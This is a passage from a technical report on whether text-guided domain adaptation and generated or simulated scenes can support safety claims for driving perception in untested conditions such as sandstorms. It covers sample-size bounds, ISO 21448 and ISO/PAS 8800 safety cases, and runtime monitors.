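| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. So an effect's name is a poor guide to what it predicts, and a developer without real fog images would have picked synthetic fog, the worse test. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, so researchers needn't photograph the real conditions. Their own results for fog and night show that this is too optimistic for claims about a single named condition.

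Loiseau and colleagues had used the same kind of synthetic fog and found a correlation of 0.70, twice as high. The two teams compared different sets of models, and perhaps different strengths of fog. A correlation measured on one set of models may not hold for another.

### Simulators that follow a prompt

A world model simulates how a scene develops, including how it responds to the car's actions, so developers can use one to test a whole driving system. Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a prompt, and the model produces camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a tropical street covered in snow.

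Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement includes no measurements of how closely they match real sensor data and names no outside evaluator. Waymo presents the ability to simulate situations its cars have never observed as an advantage, but it has no recordings from its own sensors to check those simulations against. The model can also convert dashcam video into simulated sensor data, which Waymo describes as its most realistic option, but a developer with dashcam video of a sandstorm already has real images of that condition. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* has since followed Genie 3, and Waymo would have to repeat any validation if it moved to the newer model.

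Other developers report little more. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company Wayve says early studies show that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely mirror real driving. *ZYT-World* (2026) shows generated drives in rain, fog and snow but describes its examples as "representative, not a statistical evaluation". In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) present NVIDIA's system for generating driving video from prompts, including prompts for heavy rain and a street on fire. They use the videos mainly to train perception and driving models.

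Two papers give reasons to expect errors in rare conditions. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that world models often degrade sharply outside the city, sensors or weather they were trained on. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that simulated rain can be used credibly only if it is validated against real data, as well as being controllable and repeatable.

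Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for world models used as tests:

- L0: the video looks realistic and stable.
- L1: the scene responds differently to different actions by the car.
- L2: the developer declares which conditions the training data cover and how long a simulation stays valid, and the simulator refuses tests outside those limits.
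- L3: the developer can tell whether the simulator or the driving system caused a failure.
- L4: within the declared conditions, results in simulation correlate with results in reality.

A simulated result would count as evidence of safety only at L4. Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better video followed the commanded actions less well. Two models are a small sample, but they show that realistic video isn't sufficient. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether the levels are in the right order or are sufficient together.

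By this standard, results from a simulated sandstorm don't count as evidence if the training data contained no sandstorms. Even if it did, reaching L4 would still require results from real sandstorms.

It also matters what a simulator's results correlate with. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its results for 83 driving planners correlate strongly with those of another simulation, rather than with real driving. Waabi, which develops simulators, argues that similar overall statistics, such as speeds and hard braking, don't show that a simulator is suitable for validation. It recommends comparing how a vehicle drives in identical real and simulated scenarios. A developer can't do this for a condition in which the vehicle has never driven.

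### Using a simulator to extend real tests

If some real tests exist, a simulator can make them go further. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run the same scenarios in reality and in simulation, then run many more in simulation alone. In the simplest case, the estimate is

real average − simulated average on the same scenarios + simulated average on the additional scenarios

Suppose a system fails in 10% of real tests, 6% of the same tests in simulation, and 7% of a much larger set of simulated tests. The estimated real failure rate is 10 − 6 + 7 = 11%. The real tests correct for the simulator's error, and the larger simulated set reduces the error from sampling only a few scenarios. The full method also multiplies both simulated averages by a weight, which is smaller if the simulator predicts real results poorly.

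With the best weight, n paired tests and k additional simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F)

where F is the real result of a single test and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is 0.9 and k is very large, the variance is 19% of what the real tests alone would give. A hundred real tests are then as informative as about 526 would be without the simulator.

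NVIDIA reports that its AlpaSim simulator reduces the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%. By the formula, an 83% reduction requires a correlation of at least 0.91. This claim is more informative than one about realism, but NVIDIA is reporting on its own simulator, and "up to" means the figure is a best case.

The method needs real tests, because with n = 0 there is no real average to correct the simulation and the formula is undefined. These tests must come from the conditions the estimate covers, since paired tests in clear weather measure the simulator's error in clear weather. Luo and colleagues warn that treating simulated results as equivalent to real ones can give misleading estimates. They add that estimating averages is only one part of validation, which must also cover rare outcomes and known kinds of failure.

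### Extrapolating from the source domain

Performance in one domain sometimes precisely predicts performance in another. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data from a shifted domain, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line.

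The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues report how well a line fits as R², which is 1 for a perfect fit:

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) to a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
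| Satellite images to later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

To explain the pattern, they analysed a simplified problem with two classes, each spread around its own centre. A shift moves the centres closer together by a factor α, spreads the data more widely by a factor γ, and adds a change in a random direction. For a linear classifier and data with many dimensions, the accuracies then satisfy approximately

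probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(source accuracy)

A source accuracy of 95% corresponds to a target accuracy of 87.5% if the slope α/γ is 0.7, but only 69% if it is 0.3. A developer can't determine the slope from source data and has to test several models on labelled target data to find it. The developer could use the same data to test the adapted model directly.

Some shifts show no clear linear relationship between accuracy in the familiar and new conditions, so a developer can't always use the slope from another condition. On tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. With one kind of random noise added to CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. The relationship also seems weak for driving at night, since Cityscapes scores poorly predicted night scores for the 40 models that Loiseau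 and colleagues tested.

Text-guided adaptation can also break the derivation's assumption that the classifier doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining data can do this if they contain information about the shift, and a prompt is meant to supply such information. If adaptation works, the adapted model should lie above the line for unadapted models, but we can't tell from the line how far above.

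### Estimating error from unlabelled images

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy from a model's confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled source images, for example 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 10% of the source images fall below.
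3. Run the model on unlabelled target images and count the share below the same threshold. If it is 35%, the estimated target error is 35%.

On a range of image and text datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC would suit a developer who has recordings of driving in fog but hasn't labelled them. A developer with no fog images can't carry out step 3. Running ATC on generated fog images would only estimate the error on those images, which already have labels.

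Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method works for every shift, even with unlimited unlabelled target images. In a simple example, half of the roadside shapes in the source domain are people. The model calls every tall shape a person. In the source domain, 90% of people and 30% of other objects look tall, so the model is wrong 20% of the time. In the target domain, 36% of the shapes look tall. This is compatible with at least two explanations:

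- The share of people among tall shapes, and among low ones, hasn't changed. The model's error is then 17%.
- People and objects look the same as before, but only 10% of the shapes are people. The model's error is then 28%.

The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them alone whether the correct figure is 17% or 28%. The developer also has to know something about how the target domain differs from the source.

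### One generator for training and testing

Generated tests become less reliable when the same generator also supplied the training images. Suppose that in real sandstorms 30% of pedestrians are half hidden by blowing dust, but the generator always draws pedestrians in full. Training on its pictures improves the model only on pedestrians who are fully visible:

| Pedestrians found | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
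|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 60% | 95% |
| Half hidden | 20% | 20% |
| Generated test (all fully visible) | 60% | 95% |
| Real sandstorm (30% half hidden) | 48% | 72.5% |

The adaptation helps, but the miss rate measured on the generated test pictures is 5%, while the true rate is 27.5%. Generating more pictures wouldn't expose the error. The model may also learn to rely on quirks of the generator, such as an even orange tint, which would raise its score on test pictures with the same quirks.

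A model trained with SDGPA, whose image editor is a version of Stable Diffusion, might do much better on pictures from Stable Diffusion than on real ones. The correlations that Loiseau and colleagues found don't rule this out, because all 40 of their models were trained on real Cityscapes images and so couldn't have learned the generator's quirks. When they used generated pictures for calibration or training, they avoided the problem by measuring the benefit on real images, but that isn't possible for a condition without real images.

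Using CLIP in both adaptation and testing can create the same circularity, though it is harder to notice. PØDA uses CLIP to represent what a sandstorm looks like, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. If CLIP represents a word badly, the error can affect both the adaptation and the test. Automatic quality checks can add to the problem. Ren and colleagues use a vision-language model to discard poor videos, and such a filter might reject an accurate picture of a rare condition because it looks wrong.

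Commercial tools make it easy to use one supplier for both generation and validation. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes Cosmos models for generating new weather and rare events, and AlpaSim for validating driving systems. These are separate products, and using both isn't necessarily circular, but a developer would need to know whether they share models or training data.

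Testing with a different generator helps to some extent. A physics-based fog simulator is especially useful because its errors come from its equations rather than from captioned web pictures. If a model does well on generated fog but badly on simulated fog, the developer has a discrepancy to investigate. Even if the model does well on both, the generator and the simulator may have omitted the same thing, such as water on the lens.

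## What a safety case needs to show about a named condition

A developer who wants to claim that a car is safe in sandstorms usually has to convince an assessor who works from published standards. The main standards describe how to break a safety claim into parts and what kind of evidence each part needs, but none sets a pass mark for perception in a named condition.

### What the standards require

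ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera system may work as built and still fail to detect a pedestrian in a sandstorm. ISO (2022) calls such a limit on technical capability a performance insufficiency, and calls the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. A sandstorm is only a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it has this effect.

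The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. It has separate procedures for evaluating known scenarios and for estimating the remaining risk from unknown ones. A sandstorm named in the ODD is a known scenario, even if nobody has driven the car in one. The developer therefore has to evaluate the car's response to sandstorms specifically, rather than rely on the general estimate for unknown scenarios.

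An acceptance criterion defines what level of risk is reasonable, for example a maximum number of incidents per hour. A validation target is a value the developer uses to argue that the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers derive the targets from the criterion. They start from a general principle, such as that the automated function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. They then divide the overall criterion into targets for each class of scenario and test against these in simulation, on a track or on the road, with a stated statistical confidence.

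Separate targets matter because an average can hide a high accident rate in a rare condition. If sandstorms make up 0.1% of driving and the car is 100 times as likely to have an accident in them as elsewhere, its overall accident rate is only about 10% higher than it would be without them.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 to machine learning. Its introduction explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document focuses on how to build an assurance argument for each project. ISO has marked both documents for revision, but the first editions are still current.

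The standard's data requirements are more specific. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties from it, including completeness, representativeness and independence. For example, a dataset without night images is incomplete for a system meant to work at night. By the same reasoning, a dataset without sandstorms is incomplete for an ODD that includes them.

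They also list three kinds of data: physically collected, synthetic and augmented. Simulators can supply scenes that would be difficult, expensive or unsafe to stage. Developers may therefore use simulated scenes or PØDA's restyled features, but they must still show that this data represents the condition.

The other documents take a similar approach:

- UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product, including its ODD and its machine learning. It doesn't prescribe a test score or a number of road miles.
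- AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds the argument for a machine-learned component in stages, from safety requirements through data to deployment. Its data should be relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurate and balanced. Where real samples are too dangerous or costly to collect, developers may add altered samples or data from a stand-in such as a simulator, and they have to justify doing so.
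- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024, under which data should be complete and representative of the ODD. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA applies the idea of an ODD to each machine-learned part of a system as well as to the system as a whole. According to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, this guidance doesn't explain how to derive a model's required performance from an aircraft's safety objectives.

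*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that a system can be inside its ODD and still outside what its model has learned. Its example is a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The same applies to a sandstorm if the ODD includes it but nobody has recorded one.

### How many samples a claim needs

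Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of failing on a random sample from the condition. The probability that it passes n independent samples without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were any higher, a perfect result would occur less than one time in 20.

| Independent samples, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
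|---|---|
| 0 | No bound |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The formula is undefined when n = 0. If no tests are run, the probability of seeing no failures is 1 for every value of p, so the absence of failures doesn't rule out any value of p.

A test set of 100 images, about the size of ACDC's validation set for each condition, can at best support a claim that the model fails on no more than 3% of such images. Supporting a claimed failure rate of no more than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images. Labelling that many as thoroughly as ACDC's would take around 50 working years, though a test for missed pedestrians only requires labels for pedestrians.

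These figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the number of samples needed to claim a failure rate of one in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000. If the model fails on five images out of 100, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone before they release a car.

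Those miles can come from all kinds of driving. To make the same claim about sandstorms alone, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles in sandstorms.

### Why a thousand frames may count as ten

Consecutive frames of a video show nearly the same scene. If a model misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a thirtieth of a second later, so the second frame adds little information.

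Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in groups. With n frames in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between failures in the same group, the effective number of independent samples is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer records ten drives through sandstorms, takes 300 frames from each, and finds no failures. If the 3,000 frames were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. If frames from the same drive have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent samples, and the bound is 14%. If every failure lasts for a whole drive, they are equivalent to ten samples, and the bound is 26%. A developer who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value.

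Frames from separate drives can also be related, for example if they share a storm, street or camera. Abbaspour and colleagues give two examples of datasets that are not independent. In one, neighbouring video frames appear in both the training and the test set. In the other, all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic. The paper also describes a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets whose training and test drives often pass through the same places. In that study, methods that draw road maps from camera images scored much lower in places absent from the training data.

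For a claim about sandstorms, then, the number of storms and locations may matter more than the number of images.

### Why mIoU is not a hazard rate

The bounds above apply to events that either happen or don't, such as missing a pedestrian for long enough to cause a collision. mIoU is an average over pixels and classes, so it doesn't determine how often such events happen.

Two models can have the same IoU for the person class even when one misses people that the other detects. In a test on 100 pedestrians of 1,000 pixels each, one model might label 90% of every pedestrian's pixels correctly, while another labels 90 pedestrians perfectly and misses the other ten completely. If neither labels anything else as a person, both have an IoU of 90% for that class, but a car using the second model would fail to detect ten people.

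To calculate a hazard rate from perception errors, a developer also needs to know how often the car meets pedestrians, how long one can go undetected before the situation becomes dangerous, and what happens after a miss. For example, if a car in a sandstorm meets two pedestrians per hour in its path, misses 1% of them for too long, and has a second system that brakes in 95% of those cases, the expected number of dangerous events per hour is 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001.

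Pai works backwards from such a rate to a requirement for a neural network. The network warns pilots about No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The calculation has four steps:

1. From the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, the warning system may miss a sign in at most two out of 10,000 taxi operations.
2. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if at least seven detections fail.
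3. If failures are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seven or more failures in 12. It stays below the allowed rate as long as the network misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of images.
4. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

Many networks can achieve a per-image miss rate of 10%, and a developer can measure it directly. The difficulty is in the third step. With independent failures and a 10% miss rate, the system misses about one sign in 20,000. But suppose something hides the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten, and the network detects it in every image on the other approaches. The per-image miss rate is still 10%, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate.

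Weather can cause failures of this kind, because dust that hides an object in one frame will usually hide it in the next. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set requirements. To verify those requirements, a developer has to use realistic image sequences, which for a sandstorm means testing complete encounters with pedestrians rather than isolated photographs.

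Pai also calculates that it would take 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution to check the model's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger discrepancy. The formula makes no assumption about the distribution and is conservative, so other methods could need fewer samples. The published work on text-guided adaptation includes no such calculation linking its scores to a safety requirement.

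### From adaptation to assurance

An argument that a prompt has made a car safe in sandstorms needs five premises:

1. The description identifies the condition the car will meet.
2. The method captures what matters in that condition.
3. The model performs better there as a result.
4. The improvement is sufficient for the safety requirement.
5. The developer knows how large the improvement is.

Each premise depends on the ones before it. An assessor who is 90% confident in each premise, if the earlier ones are true, can be only 59% confident that all five are true.

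A developer with enough labelled images of real sandstorms could test the model on them and skip most of the argument. If the tests show that the model meets the requirement, it doesn't matter whether the prompt was accurate or whether the adaptation had any effect. The developer needs to establish those points only when such tests are missing.

**The description identifies the condition.** To support this claim, a developer could replace "driving in a sandstorm" with measured ranges for visibility, wind, the height of the sun and dirt on the lens, and use weather records to show which combinations occur in the regions where the car will be sold. Christensen and colleagues warn that an operational design domain (ODD) is always an approximation, and that the relations between its parameters are almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather. In a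 sandstorm, for instance, wind affects visibility, and both affect how many people are outdoors. A developer can still write a good specification without any images. The evidence does not cover the next step, putting that specification into a prompt, because CLIP handles exclusions, word order and fine detail poorly.

**The method captures what matters.** A developer would list the ways a sandstorm could make the car miss a pedestrian and check that the training examples include each one. Abbaspour and colleagues list causes with cause tree analysis, which traces a hazard back to separate root causes and assigns each to a class of scenarios with its own tests. For a sandstorm, the causes might include low contrast, people partly hidden by dust, scratches on the windshield and pedestrians who cover their faces. An engineer can look for each of these in generated pictures but not in restyled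 features, and PØDA's rescaling can't hide a pedestrian. Nobody has published such a check for a text-guided method, and for an unsampled condition the list of causes comes from expert judgement.

The premise that **performance improves** has the most support. PØDA raised mIoU at night, in snow, rain, fog, sandstorms and fire, and in both directions between Cityscapes and GTA5, which makes eight improvements in eight tests. But researchers chose conditions for which they could find images, so the tests weren't a random sample of the conditions a developer might name. Even if they had been, PØDA could still make the model worse in as many as 31% of those conditions, by the same formula for zero failures. PØDA also made the labelling of traffic lights worse in rain and snow, despite the higher overall mIoU. To support a claim about pedestrians in a new condition, researchers would need controlled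 results for pedestrians in many conditions.

**The improvement is sufficient.** A developer can't judge this without a requirement, which Pai's method, for example, can derive from the allowed rate of collisions. If the car may miss at most 5% of pedestrians in its path, and adaptation reduces its miss rate from 40% to 25%, the method has worked well but the car still misses five times as many as allowed. Present results suggest that such a gap is likely in difficult conditions. PØDA's IoU for people at night is still below 30. IoU is not a miss rate, but a score this low gives no reason to assume that the model would pass.

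**The size of the improvement is known.** Direct evidence for this premise would come from independent, labelled samples of the condition. Without them, the sample-size formula gives no bound. Generated tests can't replace these samples, because error rates on generated tests may be far from the real ones. For an unsampled condition, there is therefore no evidence for this premise and incomplete evidence for the other premises.

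Sufficiency also depends on this last premise. A developer needs to know that the remaining error is below the limit, but doesn't need to know the exact size of the improvement.

### The case for extrapolating

A defender of text-guided adaptation could object that this standard is impossible to meet. Every safety case extrapolates to situations that nobody has tested. Developers test cars this year and sell them for use in later years, on roads where the cars were never tested. Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures show that even the ordinary risk of a fatal crash cannot be tested directly. If regulators required samples of every combination of weather, light and traffic, nobody could put any car, automated or ordinary, on the road.

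This objection is correct but incomplete. The disagreement is about how far a developer can extrapolate and what can support the claim where tests are missing. At least four things might provide that support.

**Low exposure.** Risk depends on how often a condition occurs as well as on how badly the car performs in it. If the car spends one hour in 10,000 in sandstorms and meets two pedestrians in its path during that hour, it can endanger at most two pedestrians per 10,000 hours, even if it fails to detect both. Calculating this bound requires only weather and traffic records, not images. But the bound is too weak for most purposes. If the limit is one dangerous event per million hours, the bound is 200 times too high. It also averages over all driving, so it can understate the risk to people who live where sandstorms are common.

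A developer with no tests in sandstorms still knows something about how the model might perform there, because the model has a record in fog and rain. Bayesian statistics can express this knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate p. In a simple version, the prior probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)^b. After n tests without a failure, this probability becomes (1 − x)^(b + n), so the prior has the same effect as b passed tests.

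With b = 100, a developer could claim a failure rate below 3% before testing anything. Claiming a rate below one in 10,000 would require a b of about 30,000. A prior can replace the missing tests, but the developer has to justify counting experience in other conditions as that many passes in this one. The published results would make this hard, because PØDA's mIoU ranges from 25 at night to 52 in fog, so results in one condition are a poor guide to results in another. Pai proposes Bayesian methods of this general kind as future work.

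If a car also has radar, the camera doesn't have to detect every pedestrian. Suppose the two together are allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and tests have shown that the radar misses one in 1,000. The camera then only has to detect 90% of the pedestrians that the radar misses. A developer could support this with 29 failure-free samples instead of about 30,000.

These samples must be cases in which the radar has failed, because the same cause may affect both sensors. Abbaspour and colleagues note in their overview of sensors that cameras have trouble in bad weather and that lidar performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow. Adding lidar to a camera may therefore help least in the worst weather. Even the smaller requirement is 29 samples, so it cannot be met without any. If the radar can meet the safety requirement alone, the safety case depends on tests of the radar and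 does not need the adapted camera.

Pai's aircraft example shows how much a second safeguard can lower the reliability required of a network. The pilot is still responsible for noticing the signs, and the network only adds a warning. A network failure therefore counts as minor, so missing a sign in one image out of ten can be acceptable.

A developer can deploy in stages, starting with a safety driver, low speeds and light dust, and extend the ODD as results come in. The standards provide for this: ISO 21448 includes field monitoring after release, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, retraining and renewed approval. If 50 cars each spend ten hours a year in sandstorms and meet two pedestrians per hour, the developer has 1,000 encounters after a year. If these were all independent and the model made no mistakes, they would support a failure rate below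 0.3%.

During that year, the safety driver and the low speed keep people safe while the developer has no evidence about the model. Staged deployment is thus a way to collect samples from the condition. Adaptation could make this period safer and reduce how often the driver has to intervene.

All four can reduce what a developer has to show about the camera, in favourable cases perhaps to very little. But the support comes from weather records, other tests, other sensors or human drivers, not from the prompt. Researchers do not yet have the record of predictions that would let the prompt support part of the claim. They would need to adapt a model to many conditions from text alone, state a miss rate for each in advance and then measure it. If the predictions were reliable across conditions as unfamiliar as sandstorms, an assessor could reasonably accept the next one with a suitable margin.

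### Uses that need no credit

Text-guided methods can still contribute to safety in ways that don't require anyone to trust an unmeasured gain.

One use of generated scenes is to find hazards. An engineer can generate scenes from hundreds of descriptions and look for those in which the model fails, such as low sun through dust or pedestrians carrying plastic sheets. Each failure points to a potential triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448, which the engineer can then investigate with real equipment. If the failure turns out to be an artifact of the generator, the company has only lost some working time. A scene that the model handles correctly is much weaker evidence, because the generator may have left out what makes the real condition difficult. Errors in the method therefore don't make the safety case too optimistic, as long as the developer uses it only to add hazards to the list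 and never removes one because the model did well on generated scenes.

Generated scenes can also guide the design of tests. Recording in rare weather is expensive, and a developer who can afford only ten days of it has to choose when and where to record. If a model does much worse on generated pictures of dust at dusk than of dust at noon, the recording team should cover dusk. ISO's examples of verification and validation include deliberately injecting potential triggering conditions, and prompts can produce candidate conditions with little effort.

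Finally, a developer can adapt the model without counting any benefit from the adaptation in the safety case. The operational design domain (ODD) then excludes sandstorms, and the safety case relies on the car avoiding them or stopping safely, perhaps with the help of a runtime monitor. If a storm catches the car before it can stop, the adapted model may still detect a pedestrian whom the old one would have missed.

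One acceptance principle that Abbaspour and colleagues mention is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This principle might favour adapting a model to the named condition from a verbal description. Adaptation with PØDA takes about half an hour per prompt, so an assessor could ask why a developer had left it out. A developer who had included it would cite it as a reasonable precaution, without claiming a particular reduction in risk.

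Even this use requires some testing. PØDA retrains the classifier, so the developer can't assume that earlier test results still apply. If the car uses the adapted classifier in all weather, the developer has to repeat the tests for every condition in the ODD and check each important class of object. Otherwise, the developer could ship a car that performs slightly better in sandstorms, which it may never encounter, but is worse at recognising traffic lights in ordinary rain.

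## Detecting and avoiding conditions that were never tested

A developer who leaves sandstorms out of the ODD has to show that the car will stay out of them, or will detect one early enough to stop somewhere safe, but no longer has to show that the car's vision system works in one. This looks easier, because a runtime monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, not find a pedestrian in the dust.

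### Three things a monitor can check

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they examine:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the current conditions are permitted. It usually applies fixed rules to measurements such as position or speed, so engineers can verify and certify it.
- An out-of-distribution monitor, or novelty monitor, checks whether an input resembles the training data. It looks only at the input, not at the network's response.
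- An out-of-model-scope monitor, or error monitor, looks for signs that the network is making a mistake. These include low confidence, unusual internal features and objects that vanish between two video frames.

Each kind of monitor can catch problems that the others miss. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a car built for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the car's ODD. If the ODD permits snow but the training data include very little of it, only a novelty monitor or an error monitor can raise an alarm. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in an ordinary sunny scene, only an error monitor can help, because the conditions are permitted and the image is familiar.

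An ODD monitor also depends on correctly interpreted measurements. Hodge and colleagues list, as one cause of unexpected data, a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. If a rule forbids driving below 3°C to avoid ice, and the thermometer reports −5°C as 23°F, a monitor that reads 23 as Celsius will let the car drive.

### The landing experiment

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The ODD permitted approaches within a set range of distances and angles, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

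They tested the system on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some of them taken from outside the permitted range. The network failed on an image if it missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. It failed on 20.2% of the images. The percentages in this table follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
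|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Error | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate on the images they accepted was therefore only slightly lower than on the full set. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since the three together caught more than twice as many errors as any one alone, but only the error monitor clearly did better than chance.

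This comparison is slightly unfair to the ODD monitor, which should reject a forbidden approach even if the network processes it correctly. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many usable images to be suitable for safety-critical systems.

### How the novelty monitor works

The novelty monitor is simple enough to describe completely:

1. For each training image, compute the brightness, the saturation (how strong the colours are), the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
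2. Fit a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. Choose a cut-off, such as the most extreme 1% of values, and record the range that remains.
4. During operation, compute the same four numbers for each new image. Reject the image if any of them is outside its range.

If the monitor accepts saturation values from 0.15 to 0.60, thick fog that lowers saturation to 0.08 triggers an alarm, while thin fog that lowers it to 0.20 does not. An engineer can see which property caused an alarm, which is much harder with a network's internal features. However, the monitor checks each property separately, so it accepts unusual combinations of ordinary values. Dario and colleagues chose this method to illustrate the principle, and more complex methods may do better.

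In a second experiment, they added artificial fog, blur, brightness and noise to the test images at three strengths. The ODD monitor couldn't respond to any of this. The ODD excludes fog by name, but the dataset gives only the aircraft's position and angles and the time of day, with no weather data for the monitor to check. The novelty monitor gave very uneven results:

| Change to the images | Network's error rate | Images rejected | Share of errors missed by the monitor |
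|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 80% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 63% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 24% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 4% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 85% |

Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected almost exactly as many images as it did without blur. This is probably because frosted blur mostly moves pixels around locally, which barely changes the four properties. With light noise, the monitor rejected practically every image, although the network handled 68% of them correctly. The monitor responds to changes in its four properties, and such changes don't reliably indicate danger.

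A developer who had tested this monitor only on heavy fog and noise would have concluded that it catches degraded images, and would have been wrong about frosted blur. A developer could make the same mistake about sandstorms if nobody had recorded one to test the monitor on.

The error monitor did worse on most of the altered images. It caught 21% to 27% of the errors in fog and only 6% of those in the heaviest noise. It inspects the features the network used to detect each runway, so it may have had little to inspect when the network found no runway.

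### The risk that an undetected condition adds

A monitor can still make a safety case stronger, even if nobody knows how the perception model performs in the excluded condition. Let w be the share of driving hours that the car spends in sandstorms, and m the share of those hours in which the monitor gives no timely alarm. During the hours without an alarm, the car drives on with an untested model. If a dangerous failure occurs in a share f of them, sandstorms add

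w × m × f

to the share of all driving hours with a dangerous failure. The developer doesn't know f, but it can't be greater than 1, so the added risk is at most w × m.

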